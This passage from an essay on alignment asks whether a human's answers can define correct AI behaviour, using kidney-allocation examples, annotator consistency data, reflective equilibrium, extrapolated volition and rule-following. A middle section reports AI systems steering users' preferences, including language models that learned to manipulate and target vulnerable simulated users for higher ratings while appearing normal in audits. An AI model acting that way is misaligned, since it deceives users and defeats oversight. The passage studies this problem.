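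The stable participants changed too, by relying more and more on the feature they already considered most important. A system should probably ignore this change if they were getting tired and looking for a shortcut, but it should follow their later answers if they were working out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which was happening, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

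Both experiments used members of the public, who had no stake in the outcome and no transplant experience, so surgeons might answer more consistently. But the instability isn't limited to questions about kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier work in which between 8 and 20 per cent of people changed their answer on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

### How consistent annotators are

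Companies that train AI systems on human ratings rarely show the same response to the same annotator twice, so there are few figures for how often annotators agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one small test. Participants compared pairs of AI responses to questions they had asked earlier, with one response in each pair written with access to personal information about them and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. They did so 74 per cent of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59 per cent of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

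Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in a dataset called PRISM in which someone rated an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator saw "Hello" answered with a friendly offer of help three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. They classify 57 per cent of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion but have to give one. The political scientist Philip Converse reported the same thing in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they gave months later. Ghafouri and colleagues classify another 32 per cent as constructed preferences, which people form as they answer. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.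 These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes.

There is more evidence on how often different annotators agree, and the results depend heavily on the question:

- *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had nine people rate 300 AI responses. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, close to the maximum of 1.
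- In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people judged whether a response broke a specified rule. They agreed 88.9 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Kappa corrects for luck, so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.
- In *TaP* (2025), annotators picked the better of two responses or called a tie, and agreement approached 80 per cent.
- In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts rated emotional support from AI systems. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a response soothed the user, but only 0.40 for how far it endorsed what the user said.

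A vague question can lower agreement even among people with firm opinions. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they may disagree even though each is consistent. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most disagreements in the datasets they studied to causes such as underspecified tasks and differences in response style, and argued that developers shouldn't treat these disagreements as simple noise.

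### Noise, context and history

These findings affect the query definition in three different ways. All the probabilities in the kidney examples below are invented.

**Noise.** Suppose the surgeon says "A" with probability 0.7 and "B" with probability 0.3 each time she considers the two files, regardless of the wording or her earlier answers. H(x) is then a probability instead of a name, as in the version of debate with a random oracle. Asking repeatedly helps, since the majority of five independent answers will be "A" about 84 per cent of the time. The system has a fixed probability to match, and the engineers can check whether it has learned the 0.7.

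They still have to decide what the system should do with that probability. It could always choose A, or choose A in seven cases out of ten. If the probability were 0.5, there would be no majority to follow. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person may waver because she has no preference between the patients, but who gets the kidney still matters to them.

**Context.** Now suppose the surgeon says "A" with probability 0.8 when the page lists years of life first, and 0.4 when it lists years of waiting first. Her answer depends on the context c as well as on the case x, so we have to write H(x, c). Asking her a thousand times with years of life at the top would estimate the 0.8 precisely but wouldn't reveal that she favours B under the other layout.

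Writing H(x, c) makes H a well-defined function again, but the hospital has to give the kidney to someone, and nothing about the patients determines the page layout c, so somebody has to choose it. Showing each layout half the time gives A a probability of 0.6. If years of life comes first on fewer than a quarter of the pages, B wins. Whoever sets that proportion can therefore decide who gets the kidney without altering either patient's file or overruling the surgeon.

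A stricter rule is to accept an answer only if it stays the same in every context, but not every change in the surgeon's answer is a mistake. If she learns that B delayed his transplant to nurse his wife, her answer probably should change. That fact belongs in x, while the order of the lines on the page belongs in c. Most people would agree about these two examples, but they may disagree about a photograph of each patient, which could distract the surgeon or remind her that she is choosing between people. To sort such details into x and c, the designers need to know what ought to influence her, which is itself a value question.

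The surgeon's answer may also depend on what she has already been asked. Suppose she says "A" with probability 0.6 when the kidney question comes first, but 0.3 just after reading about a woman who died in her seventh year on the waiting list. We then have to write H(x, c, h), where h is the list of earlier questions and answers. Ten questions can come in more than 3.6 million orders, so no experiment could try them all on her.

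Her answers are no longer independent either. If she remembers saying "A" and repeats it to be consistent, asking her five times gives the hospital no more information than asking once. Her measured stability would be 100 per cent even if she had made up her mind only when first asked. A test that repeats questions can therefore miss constructed preferences, which is one reason Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the patients and features.

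In the debate protocol with a random H, which needs independent answers, H would therefore have to be the profession instead of one surgeon. Debate with an unvarying H can have a similar problem even though it asks the surgeon only one question, because the procedure it checks may ask her 10,000. If she had read all the files, her judgement of number 6,214 might have depended on the 6,213 before it, but the verifier shows her that file on its own. Her fresh answer may well be better, but it isn't necessarily the one she would have given in the long procedure that the debate is meant to stand in for.

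The history of questions matters most when a machine chooses each question based on earlier answers, as Turing reductions do. An ordinary oracle's answer doesn't depend on what the machine asked before, but each question put to a person may change how they answer the next one.

### When the system changes the answer

A system that chooses c and h can use them to steer the person's answer. Suppose the hospital trains its system to make recommendations the surgeon agrees with, and lets it lay out the page. If it always recommends A and uses the two layouts equally often, she agrees 60 per cent of the time, on the invented figures above. If it still recommends A but always puts years of life first, she agrees 80 per cent of the time. The system has learned nothing more about her values, but by the query definition it looks better aligned. Wyeth's requirement that a machine must not damage a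 person's preferences while learning them was meant to rule out gains of this kind.

Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Chan and others in which people's kidney choices varied with the kind of feedback they received and its source. Such influence can also last beyond a single answer. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. A standard Markov decision process describes a system that repeatedly acts, changes the state of the world and receives a reward. Their version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the world, and the reward for an action depends on which θ is used to evaluate it.

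In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Before he has seen any, Bob never wants to see them, even in a future where he has come to believe them. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he always wants to see them. Carroll and colleagues call this case normatively ambiguous because no single way of acting is best by the standards of every θ that Bob could have.

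One possible goal is to satisfy Bob as he is at each moment, by maximizing the sum of

R(θₜ, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

over all times t. Here θₜ is Bob's cognitive state at time t, sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is the system's action and R is the reward. The first conspiracy theory earns −100, because the old Bob judges it. Every later one earns 100, because the new Bob does. Over ten steps the total is 800, so the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come close to having this goal.

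Another possible goal replaces θₜ with θ₀, so that Bob's original self judges everything. This protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a patient's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy thoughts he would otherwise have come to question.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such goals. Each one either rewards influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations. The mathematics alone can't identify the right goal, because the same numbers may describe drawing someone into a conspiracy theory or giving them a good education, which most people would welcome. The researchers are still cautiously hopeful, because people help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of which preferences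 should count.

Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and others tested the danger by training language models on feedback from simulated users. Some of the models learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, models could learn to identify and target them while treating everyone else normally, so an audit of the average user would have found little wrong.

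### Which answers are stable

Defenders of the query definition can reply that most everyday judgements are nothing like this. Anyone can predict, for example, that a person would rather have milk than bleach in her tea. The word "constructed" can also make the problem sound worse than it is. The review article *Values and preferences* argues that whether preferences are constructed depends on what the word means, and that if it means only that context affects them, they are always constructed. An answer can also be worked out afresh each time and still be stable, as when a person repeats a sum and always gets the same result.

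The data support the reply for three kinds of question. People's answers are very stable when one option is much better by their own standards, as with the easy kidney pairs. Different people also tend to agree when the question is specific, as when annotators check a response against a stated rule. The third kind is a familiar choice in a narrow setting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject preferences as a general target for alignment, accept that a single score can represent what people want when they buy groceries or plan a trip, because people are willing to trade one value against another in those settings.

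Experience may also help people choose consistently. Economists finally eliminated the preference reversals in markets that repeated the choices, gave feedback and harshly penalized inconsistency. People may have had preferences all along and needed practice to express them, or they may have learned consistent ones from the penalties. Either way, a surgeon choosing between two patients gets no comparable feedback, because she never learns what would have happened if she had chosen the other.

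The importance of a question is a poor guide to how consistently people answer it. The annotator who gave "Hello" three different scores was rating something trivial, while participants' answers to easy questions of life and death were almost perfectly stable. Averaging over many annotators doesn't always remove the effect of inconsistency. In the harmfulness data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators also tended to rate requests as less harmful, and that removing the least consistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. It is not yet known whether AI systems trained on the filtered ratings would be any better.

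A defender could accept all this and require the system to match H only where her answer stays the same when wording, order and history change. H would then be a partial function, with no value for the remaining cases. This definition is workable for much of what people ask of AI systems, but the stable cases are the least informative about how people trade one value against another. The hospital's formula adds w points for each year of waiting to the years of life gained. If the surgeon always prefers a patient who would gain 20 years and has waited one year to a patient who would gain 5 and has waited four, then w is below 5. If she also always prefers a patient who would gain 10 years and has waited eight to one who would gain 13 and has waited two, then w is above 0.5. The choice between A and B depends on whether w is above or below 2, so her stable answers don't settle it. To narrow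 the range, the hospital has to ask her about more evenly matched patients, and people waver most on such questions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A transplant service could set w this way after hearing from surgeons and patients, and publish it. Its system would then use a public rule to choose between A and B, and the surgeon's answer on a particular morning would be one contribution to the debate over that rule.

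## Whether reflection leads to one answer

With enough information and time to think, a surgeon who wavers between two patients today might find the reasons that decide the case. She might then name the same patient however the page was laid out. On this view, her unstable answers don't undermine the query definition, because the machine only has to match the answer she would reach after that reflection.

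This repair works only if further thought eventually stops changing her answer, and if she reaches the same final answer whatever she reads first and whatever mood she starts in. If her answer always settles but the result depends on those starting conditions, "her answer after enough reflection" doesn't pick out one answer.

### From Rawls to coherent extrapolated volition

John Rawls described the process in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with moral judgements that she makes calmly and with nothing to gain, and looks for principles that would explain them. The principles never fit perfectly at first, so she revises some principles and some judgements until they support each other. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. He assumed that different people's equilibria would either roughly agree or divide along a few lines that match the traditional moral theories.

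Ideal-adviser theories define what is good for a person by what an improved version of her would want. The obvious definition, what she would want if she knew everything, fails when she would benefit from learning something. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, which crazy88 co-wrote for LessWrong, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up the session times, but her fully informed self already knows them and doesn't want to look them up. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by defining a person's good as what her fully informed and rational self would want her actual self to want. In 1989 David Lewis defined a value as something we would want to want if we had imagined it as fully as possible.

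*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied a similar idea to all of humanity. An AI would model people's minds to work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had developed further together. It would then act on the result. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense he wants box B.

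Most cases need a longer extrapolation, and Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong with it. "Spread" means the result is unpredictable. For example, the surgeon might be equally likely to end up giving each year of waiting one point or three. "Muddle" means her wishes conflict, so that she would regret choosing either patient. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self.

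The word "coherent" means that the AI should act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and few strongly oppose them, because Yudkowsky doesn't assume that everyone's will agree. Where people's futures diverge, the AI should leave their options open. It should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and a clear, strong preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. Yudkowsky doubted parts of this scheme even in the original document, because a rule that demands too much agreement could make it hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

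Another researcher had hoped to infer people's values from their behaviour by treating their choices as flawed attempts to maximize some fixed quantity. Christiano objected that this assumes people have already resolved their conflicts. The past decisions of a committee that is still arguing may not reveal the bargain its members would eventually accept. He preferred to have the machine predict the outcome of a hypothetical deliberation that ran until it had converged well enough. This would not require a theory of how the members' minds work.

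That answers the worry about stopping, but it doesn't establish that there is only one place to stop. In the same exchange, Christiano himself mentioned that people's preferences about their own preferences may evolve differently depending on the path they take. Yudkowsky also accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, and was content with any that made a good place to live.

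### One adviser and many lives

An adviser comparing A's future with B's must know what each would be like to live. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that no adviser can know this for all the lives she might have to compare, and calls the approach "unworkable". His argument assumes that some lives can be judged only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one can make a person unable to experience another as the person living it does. For instance, someone who remembers years as a concert pianist can't discover what life without music is like for a person who has never missed it.

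In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern reconstructs the argument as a series of choices, each with a drawback. An adviser who never lives a life lacks information about it. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she sees the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she will have one particular outlook by then and may misjudge lives she led with a very different one. Recovering so many memories at once might also drive her mad.

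Even an adviser who survives all this will have different opinions at different times, and nothing about her determines which of those opinions counts. She may also become so used to perfection that she thinks the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as a healthy person might think she would be better off dead than living with a severe brain injury.

Connie Rosati's 1995 objection is about authority as well as knowledge. As Norlin (1995) explains in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of her article, Rosati holds that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. Full information could change the surgeon's motives so thoroughly that she has no reason to listen to her fully informed self. Rosati also doubts that anyone could be fully informed, because appreciating different lives takes different character traits and nobody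 can have all of them at once. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies to the objection about authority that a person's ideals for herself, including ideals about whom to become, are already part of her motivation.

Other defenders lower the standard. Gwern thinks Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never errs, which is more than any moral theory can deliver. Stephen Campbell suggested that the adviser could compare lives in pairs and get the ranking roughly right, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Crazy88 and a co-author replace the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. A computer simulates many versions of the person who have developed along different paths, and they vote and trade with one another. No version has to live two lives, so none needs amnesia, and the vote combines their views into one. But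 no delegate has experienced every life under discussion, and if most paths lead to madness, most randomly chosen delegates will be mad.

The parliament is easier to defend as a method for finding out roughly what somebody values than as a definition of it. Crazy88 makes this distinction and defends extrapolating one person's wishes only as a method. The query definition needs the parliament to serve as a definition, because the machine has to match H exactly. If 51 of 100 delegates favour A under one way of choosing delegates, and 49 do under another, then H(x) depends on how the delegates are chosen. If Sobel is right, some queries to the oracle have no answer because nobody is in a position to give one. The parliament does give an answer, but only by using a voting rule that the surgeon may never have accepted.

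### Four cases in two orders

Suppose the surgeon wants to choose w, the weight the hospital gives to a year of waiting. She considers four pairs of patients and has a firm first reaction to each.

| Case | Patient with more to gain | Patient with the longer wait | Her first verdict | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gains 20 years, waited 4 | gains 8 years, waited 9 | longer wait | w above 2.4 |
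| 2 | gains 15 years, waited 5 | gains 10 years, waited 7 | longer wait | w above 2.5 |
| 3 | gains 30 years, waited 1 | gains 21 years, waited 7 | more to gain | w below 1.5 |
| 4 | gains 25 years, waited 2 | gains 20 years, waited 6 | more to gain | w below 1.25 |

No value of w fits all four verdicts, so she has to give some of them up. She proceeds roughly as Rawls describes. She adopts a weight that fits the cases so far, and when a new verdict conflicts with that weight, she abandons whichever of the two has fewer verdicts supporting it. If she abandons a verdict, she stops counting it as evidence and looks for what misled her.

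If she takes the cases in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the first two lead her to set w at 3. She reasons that a patient's place in the queue is a claim others should respect. Case 3 goes against this, but one verdict doesn't outweigh two, so she decides that she gave the thirty years too much weight. She dismisses case 4 for the same reason. She ends with w = 3, so the original patient B beats A by 28 points to 23.

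Now suppose she takes them in the order 3, 4, 1, 2. She sets w at 1 because she thinks a kidney should go where it does the most good. When she reaches the patients with long waits, she attributes her sympathy to guilt about people she has seen at the clinic every week. She ends with w = 1, and A beats B by 21 points to 16.

Both results are stable because, if she goes through the cases again, each verdict she has abandoned still conflicts with two that she has kept. She has the same facts, cases and method either way, and a machine that predicts her perfectly will predict both results. Her answer after reflection is therefore H(x, π), where π is the path she takes, and the patients' files do not determine π.

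The order would not matter if every verdict had a fixed weight and she added them up at the end, since a sum is the same in any order. Here the verdicts would tie at two against two, and she would need a fifth case. The order matters in this example because a principle she has already adopted changes how much a later verdict counts. This effect is hard to remove without losing much of the point of reflective equilibrium, which is supposed to let people use a good principle to recognize a prejudice.

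Groups must also choose whether to reflect before or after combining their views. A reader of *CEV*, an essay on the tension between coherence and extrapolation, suggested making humanity's wishes coherent first and extrapolating them afterwards. Suppose three surgeons start with weights of 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5, and reflection moves any weight to 1 or 3, whichever is nearer. If they reflect separately and then average, they reach 1, 3 and 3, which average 2.33, and B gets the kidney. If they average first, they get 1.83, which reflection moves to 1, and A gets the kidney.

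Having several right answers is not always a problem for an oracle. The dinner host with five quarrelsome acquaintances could choose any of five peaceful pairs and have a pleasant evening. The hospital could also accept any of the right answers if it didn't matter which patient got the kidney.

### Choosing the idealization

A defender could say that the surgeon should notice the effect of order and choose the better path. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks what "better" could mean here. The essay challenges the view that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after some process of idealization. This view needs a reason to exclude processes such as brainwashing, which also changes what people value.

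We usually choose how to use an instrument by what makes it most accurate. David Enoch uses a watch as a comparison, in a passage that Gwern quotes. We put a fresh battery in a watch because its reading is supposed to match the time. If the reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, if an answer is right because the surgeon would reach it on reflection, we can't choose between methods of reflection by how often they find the right answer.

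Carlsmith considers three other ways to choose. One is to give the person all the facts, but a mind that could hold them all would be nothing like hers. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that compute something no human can understand. That being may have discovered something precious, or may no longer value anything the original Carlsmith cared about. Similarly, few people would decide whether to put a dog down by consulting a descendant of the dog with a galaxy-sized brain. It is also unclear why knowing all the facts would determine what a person should want for its own sake if knowing some of them does not.

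Another way is to use the method the person endorses today. But she may be as torn about methods as she is about kidneys, and her choice may depend on things such as the weather or what she ate for breakfast. The rule would also mean she could not be wrong about methods. She could not reject a form of reflection on the grounds that it would lead her to give up something she values, though people do reason this way.

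The remaining option is the method she would endorse after idealization, but this is circular until someone specifies the idealization. A method can also pass this test too easily, because a process that turned the surgeon into someone who cares only about paperclips would probably leave her grateful for it. Carlsmith gives a less fanciful case, in which a novel that contains no falsehoods reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether her ideal self has read the book, and if she reads it, she will say that it helped her see the truth.

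To avoid circularity, Yudkowsky wanted to start with changes that we can specify, such as more knowledge and faster thought, and then ask the improved people how to continue. One of Carlsmith's readers made a similar case for small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. The first steps would remove burdens such as exhaustion or the threat of war, and most people would trust a version of themselves without those. The reader conceded that even simple steps can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires, and that the hard choices return after the obvious improvements. Carlsmith also can't find a natural place to stop, because if ten copies of a person should check each step for a thousand years, a hundred copies could check it for a million.

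So the choice of idealization, p, is one more input, and the reflected answer becomes H(x, p). Asking H to choose p is circular, because H's choice would also depend on the idealization used. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are advisers whom a person may follow or ignore, and that she partly creates her values by deciding which to follow. If that is right, a machine couldn't learn all of her values even by predicting her perfectly, because she has yet to decide some questions.

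### Neither better, nor worse, nor equal

Reflection might also end with the surgeon certain that neither patient has the stronger claim. A small change to one claim can test whether the two are equal. Suppose the doctors revise A's expected gain from twenty years to twenty years and one month. If the claims had been equal, the extra month would make A's stronger. So if the surgeon still thinks that neither is stronger, they were not equal before.

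Joseph Raz took this pattern as a sign that the two options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them is true. Ruth Chang thinks they can be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Her main argument can be adapted to the kidney case. A patient who has waited one year, like A, but would gain only a month of life clearly has a weaker claim than B. Suppose this patient's prospects improve a month at a time until they equal A's. One extra month of the same good surely can't make two comparable claims incomparable, so A and B must be comparable too. Critics distrust this argument because it resembles the puzzle about removing grains from a heap, where every small step seems harmless but the conclusion is absurd. John Broome explains the pattern by arguing that "better" is vague, like "heap", and has no sharp boundary in such cases.

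These theories differ on how H can answer the query. For Raz, H has no answer. For Broome, H has several, one for each acceptable way of making "better" precise. For Chang, H has a definite answer that a query offering only "A" and "B" leaves out. The hospital's formula can't express any of these views as long as w is a single number. At w = 2 both patients score 22, so an extra month raises A's score to 22.08 and A gets the kidney. A range of weights does better. If every weight from 1 to 3 is acceptable, some favour A and others favour B, even with the extra month.

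More reflection won't help if the options really are on a par. Chang thinks that a person can then commit to one of them, and that the commitment gives her a reason she didn't have before. This is one source of Carlsmith's idea that people create some of their values. A machine could choose for the surgeon, but that wouldn't mean it had discovered a commitment of hers.

### What happens when people deliberate

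Experiments on moral reflection have mostly been short. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman returned to the order effects they had found in philosophers and told some participants to think carefully, consider how they would react to a differently worded case, and wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. The order and wording of the cases affected their judgements just as much, even among philosophers. Reflection has some benefits, though. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) gave people either a good or a bad argument in defence of a harmless act that most of them found disgusting. The good argument was more persuasive than the bad one only when people had two minutes to think about it.

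Discussion can bring people's opinions closer together or drive them further apart, depending on who takes part. In 2005 Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein put about 60 Colorado residents into small groups, each drawn from either a liberal city or a conservative one, to discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex unions. Opinions within the groups became more alike, while the two cities moved further apart. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters of all parties for a long weekend with balanced briefings and trained moderators, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the most divisive issues. To predict the outcome of deliberation, a machine would therefore need information about who takes part.

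Christian List and colleagues (2013) found that deliberation at earlier events of this type tended to bring people's rankings closer to a pattern in which everyone places the options along the same line, such as from left to right, and prefers those closer to their own position. This is a subtler kind of convergence, in which people can agree about what is at stake in a choice and still disagree about what to choose. Moral philosophers, who have reflected for longer than anyone in these studies, remain divided. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, the three main families of moral theory each attracted about a third of the philosophers who responded.

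None of this measures whether one person would reach the same conclusion through two long, different lines of reflection, as the repair requires. Nobody can test this on the surgeon, because she would remember the first line of reflection during the second. Agreement within a group is also weak evidence, since people may agree to get along.

### Acting only where the idealizations agree

The best reply for the convergence side is that a machine may not need a single answer. Carlsmith grants that hardly any plausible idealized version of a person would devote her life to eating bricks or torturing cats, however much these versions differ about subtler things. A system could act only where every reasonable idealized version agrees, and they might agree about most of what people fear from a badly aligned machine. The surgeon's idealized versions might also all give the same answer to some questions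 on which she wavers today.

In the hospital, suppose the reasonable idealizations give every weight from 1 to 3. When one patient would gain more years and the other has waited longer, the system divides the difference in years gained by the difference in years waited. Every weight favours the patient with more to gain if this ratio is above 3, and the one who has waited longer if it is below 1. Between 1 and 3, different idealizations favour different patients. A and B fall in this range because their ratio is ten divided by five, or 2. If the differences are spread evenly from zero to twenty years of life and from zero to ten years of waiting, about 42 per cent of pairs with this conflict have a ratio between 1 and 3.

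Agreement can also support a change of policy without settling how far the change should go. If the present rule ignores waiting, all the idealizations can agree to raise w from 0 to 1 and disagree only about raising it further.

Leaving options open is a sensible response to disagreement when the question can wait, but a donated kidney lasts only a day or two outside the body. If the system declines to choose, somebody else must choose or the kidney is wasted, so the hospital needs a fallback such as a lottery, the surgeon's opinion or the old rule. The hospital then uses that fallback in 42 per cent of the contested cases, and the idealizations may disagree about the fallback too. Yudkowsky's preference for "no" over "yes" has a similar drawback, because it protects people from drastic mistakes by preserving their existing arrangements, whether good or bad.

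Somebody must also decide which idealizations are reasonable. Adding one can only shrink the area of agreement or leave it unchanged, so a single eccentric method could leave the system unable to act. But the designers could get nearly any result they wanted by removing the methods that give a different one. Carlsmith's question of how to choose an idealization therefore becomes the question of which ones to include. This may be easier to answer, because people can often agree to exclude brainwashing without agreeing on the ideal way to think.

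Some people would still bet on convergence, reasoning that they gain by deferring to reflection if it leads everyone to the same place and lose nothing if it doesn't. Another of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that this is true only for people with few firm values. Someone with settled convictions can lose them to the more or less arbitrary result of a process she barely understands.

*The view from manywhere*, an article on welfare economics, proposes focusing on a person's ability to confront the different judgements she might make, rather than looking for her one enlightened judgement. The hospital could do this by showing the surgeon both of her possible conclusions, w = 1 and w = 3, with the cases and reasons that led to each, and asking her to decide. Her decision would be informed and her own. But the hospital would have to get it from the living surgeon, and she might choose differently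 if she saw the conclusions in the other order.

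## Whether the oracle can be wrong

Suppose the surgeon studies both conclusions, w = 1 and w = 3, and settles on 3, which means B should get the kidney. But at the end of a twenty-hour shift she reads "waited six years" in B's file as "waited six months", which cuts his score to 11.5 points against A's 23, and she names A. One system predicts the misreading and also names A. Another reads the file correctly and names B, as she would have the next morning. Under the naive query definition, only the first system is aligned.

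If the surgeon's answer determines which patient is the right one, she can't make a mistake, and A was the right patient that night because she said so. An answer that a system got from her by rearranging the page would be right for the same reason. If her answer doesn't determine this, some other factor makes B the right patient, and she was wrong. But the condition M(x) = H(x) doesn't include that other factor. A machine that followed that factor would sometimes have to answer differently from H, which the definition always counts as a failure.

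Anyone who discounts the answers a human oracle gives when tired needs a reason. The obvious reason is that tired people get things wrong, but this already assumes a standard that their answers fail to meet.

### Judgements that determine and judgements that track

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether those things are pious because the gods love them. Both sides can agree on exactly which things are pious and which the gods love, but they disagree about which fact explains the other.

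The philosopher Crispin Wright, in *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1987, finds the same ambiguity in a statement about colour:

X is red if and only if normally functioning observers would see X as red in normal circumstances.

A "normal" observer may be a typical one, who sees as most people do most of the time. In that case, people's responses make things red, and most people can't be wrong about what is red in ordinary light. Or "normal" may mean that the observer's ability to detect red works properly. Then things are red whether or not anyone responds to them, and most people could be wrong if their eyes were faulty. The sentence about X can be true on either meaning.

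The tests that Wright later proposed for telling the two cases apart are set out clearly by Piazza (2011), in *An Epistemology for the Platonist?*. They apply to statements of the form

p ↔ (C → Jp),

where p is a claim, C describes good conditions for judging it, and Jp means that somebody judges that p. Judgement determines the truth of p only if C passes several tests, of which three matter here:

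- C must have real content. "Whatever conditions guarantee the right answer" would make the formula true of any subject at all, including the weather.
- We must be able to see that the formula is true by reflection alone. If people in condition C get the answer right only because their eyes or their training happen to be good, they are reliable detectors of something independent of them.
- C must not presuppose facts of the kind that the judgements are supposed to create. Piazza's example is a rule that an object must keep the same colour while somebody looks at it, which assumes that the object already has a colour.

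A patient's consent to a transplant does well on all three. C might require that she is awake, knows the risks and is under no threat. These conditions are substantive, and none is defined in terms of whether she consents. Anyone who understands consent can also see that saying yes under these conditions amounts to consenting.

The claim that B ought to get the kidney does worse. We can require the surgeon to be rested, to have read both files correctly and to have no stake in the outcome. But reflection alone doesn't show that such a surgeon must be right. A patient who thinks the surgeon gives too little weight to waiting time may be mistaken, but he isn't confused about what "ought" means. Adding to C that she gives waiting time its proper weight would guarantee the right answer, but only because C would then contain that answer.

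Someone who believes that moral truth is whatever impartial people would judge it to be will reject this verdict on the kidney. Wright was willing to consider that being funny consists in a disposition to amuse people, but he found the same idea about morality very implausible, because a thing's tendency to stir moral feelings doesn't seem to give anyone the kind of reason to act that a moral judgement gives.

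### The disposition to make mistakes

A gap between what a person would answer and what she should answer also appears in arithmetic, where no values are in dispute. Saul Kripke made it famous in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum she has done fits both functions, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer for her.

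Kripke rejected the natural reply that she would have said 125 if asked earlier, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If what a person meant by "plus" were whatever she would say, someone who regularly forgets to carry the one would be correctly calculating a different function, not adding wrongly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, Kripke held that the relation between what a person means and what she later does is "normative, not descriptive". Many philosophers deny that meanings create obligations, but most accept the weaker point that an account of meaning must distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The query definition defines M(x) by what H would say, so H's answers cannot be incorrect.

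Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, thinks that a person's dispositions, taken together, can supply the missing standard. Suppose a man calls a raccoon a "cat" in poor light. He is wrong because his answer conflicts with more firmly rooted dispositions. He would call the same animal a raccoon if he came closer, and he believes that cats don't turn into raccoons when the light improves. On this view, any single answer can be wrong, but only because it conflicts with the speaker's own dispositions.

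This is the most promising way to avoid both sides of the dilemma. The surgeon's tired answer is an error because she would withdraw it on rereading the file, and because she treats six years consistently in all her other answers. The machine should then match the pattern that best fits H's answers as a whole, even where that pattern differs from H(x) for a particular x.

The approach gives no verdict where her answers are evenly divided, as they were when two of her reactions supported a high w and two a low one. It also can't detect a bias that affects all her answers. If she consistently undervalued patients from poor districts, and would defend each decision when asked, no answer would conflict with the others. Jackman accepts the equivalent result for arithmetic, where a person whose dispositions mostly favoured quus would, surprisingly, have meant quus. That is tolerable for the meaning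 of a word because the person who means quus has no grounds for complaint, but the undervalued patients would. Boghossian (1989) rejects even the claim about words, and argues that what a person means does not depend on anyone's judgement.

### A debater who may overrule the human

Researchers on scalable oversight mostly assume that H can be wrong, and ask how much error a procedure can survive. In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, described the problem with a human oracle of the form

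H: X → ΔY.

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. H is random because it maps each question to a distribution over answers, as in the version of debate for answers that vary. M is again the long procedure that the debate stands in for. The whole approach then depends on the single claim that M(H) is safe.

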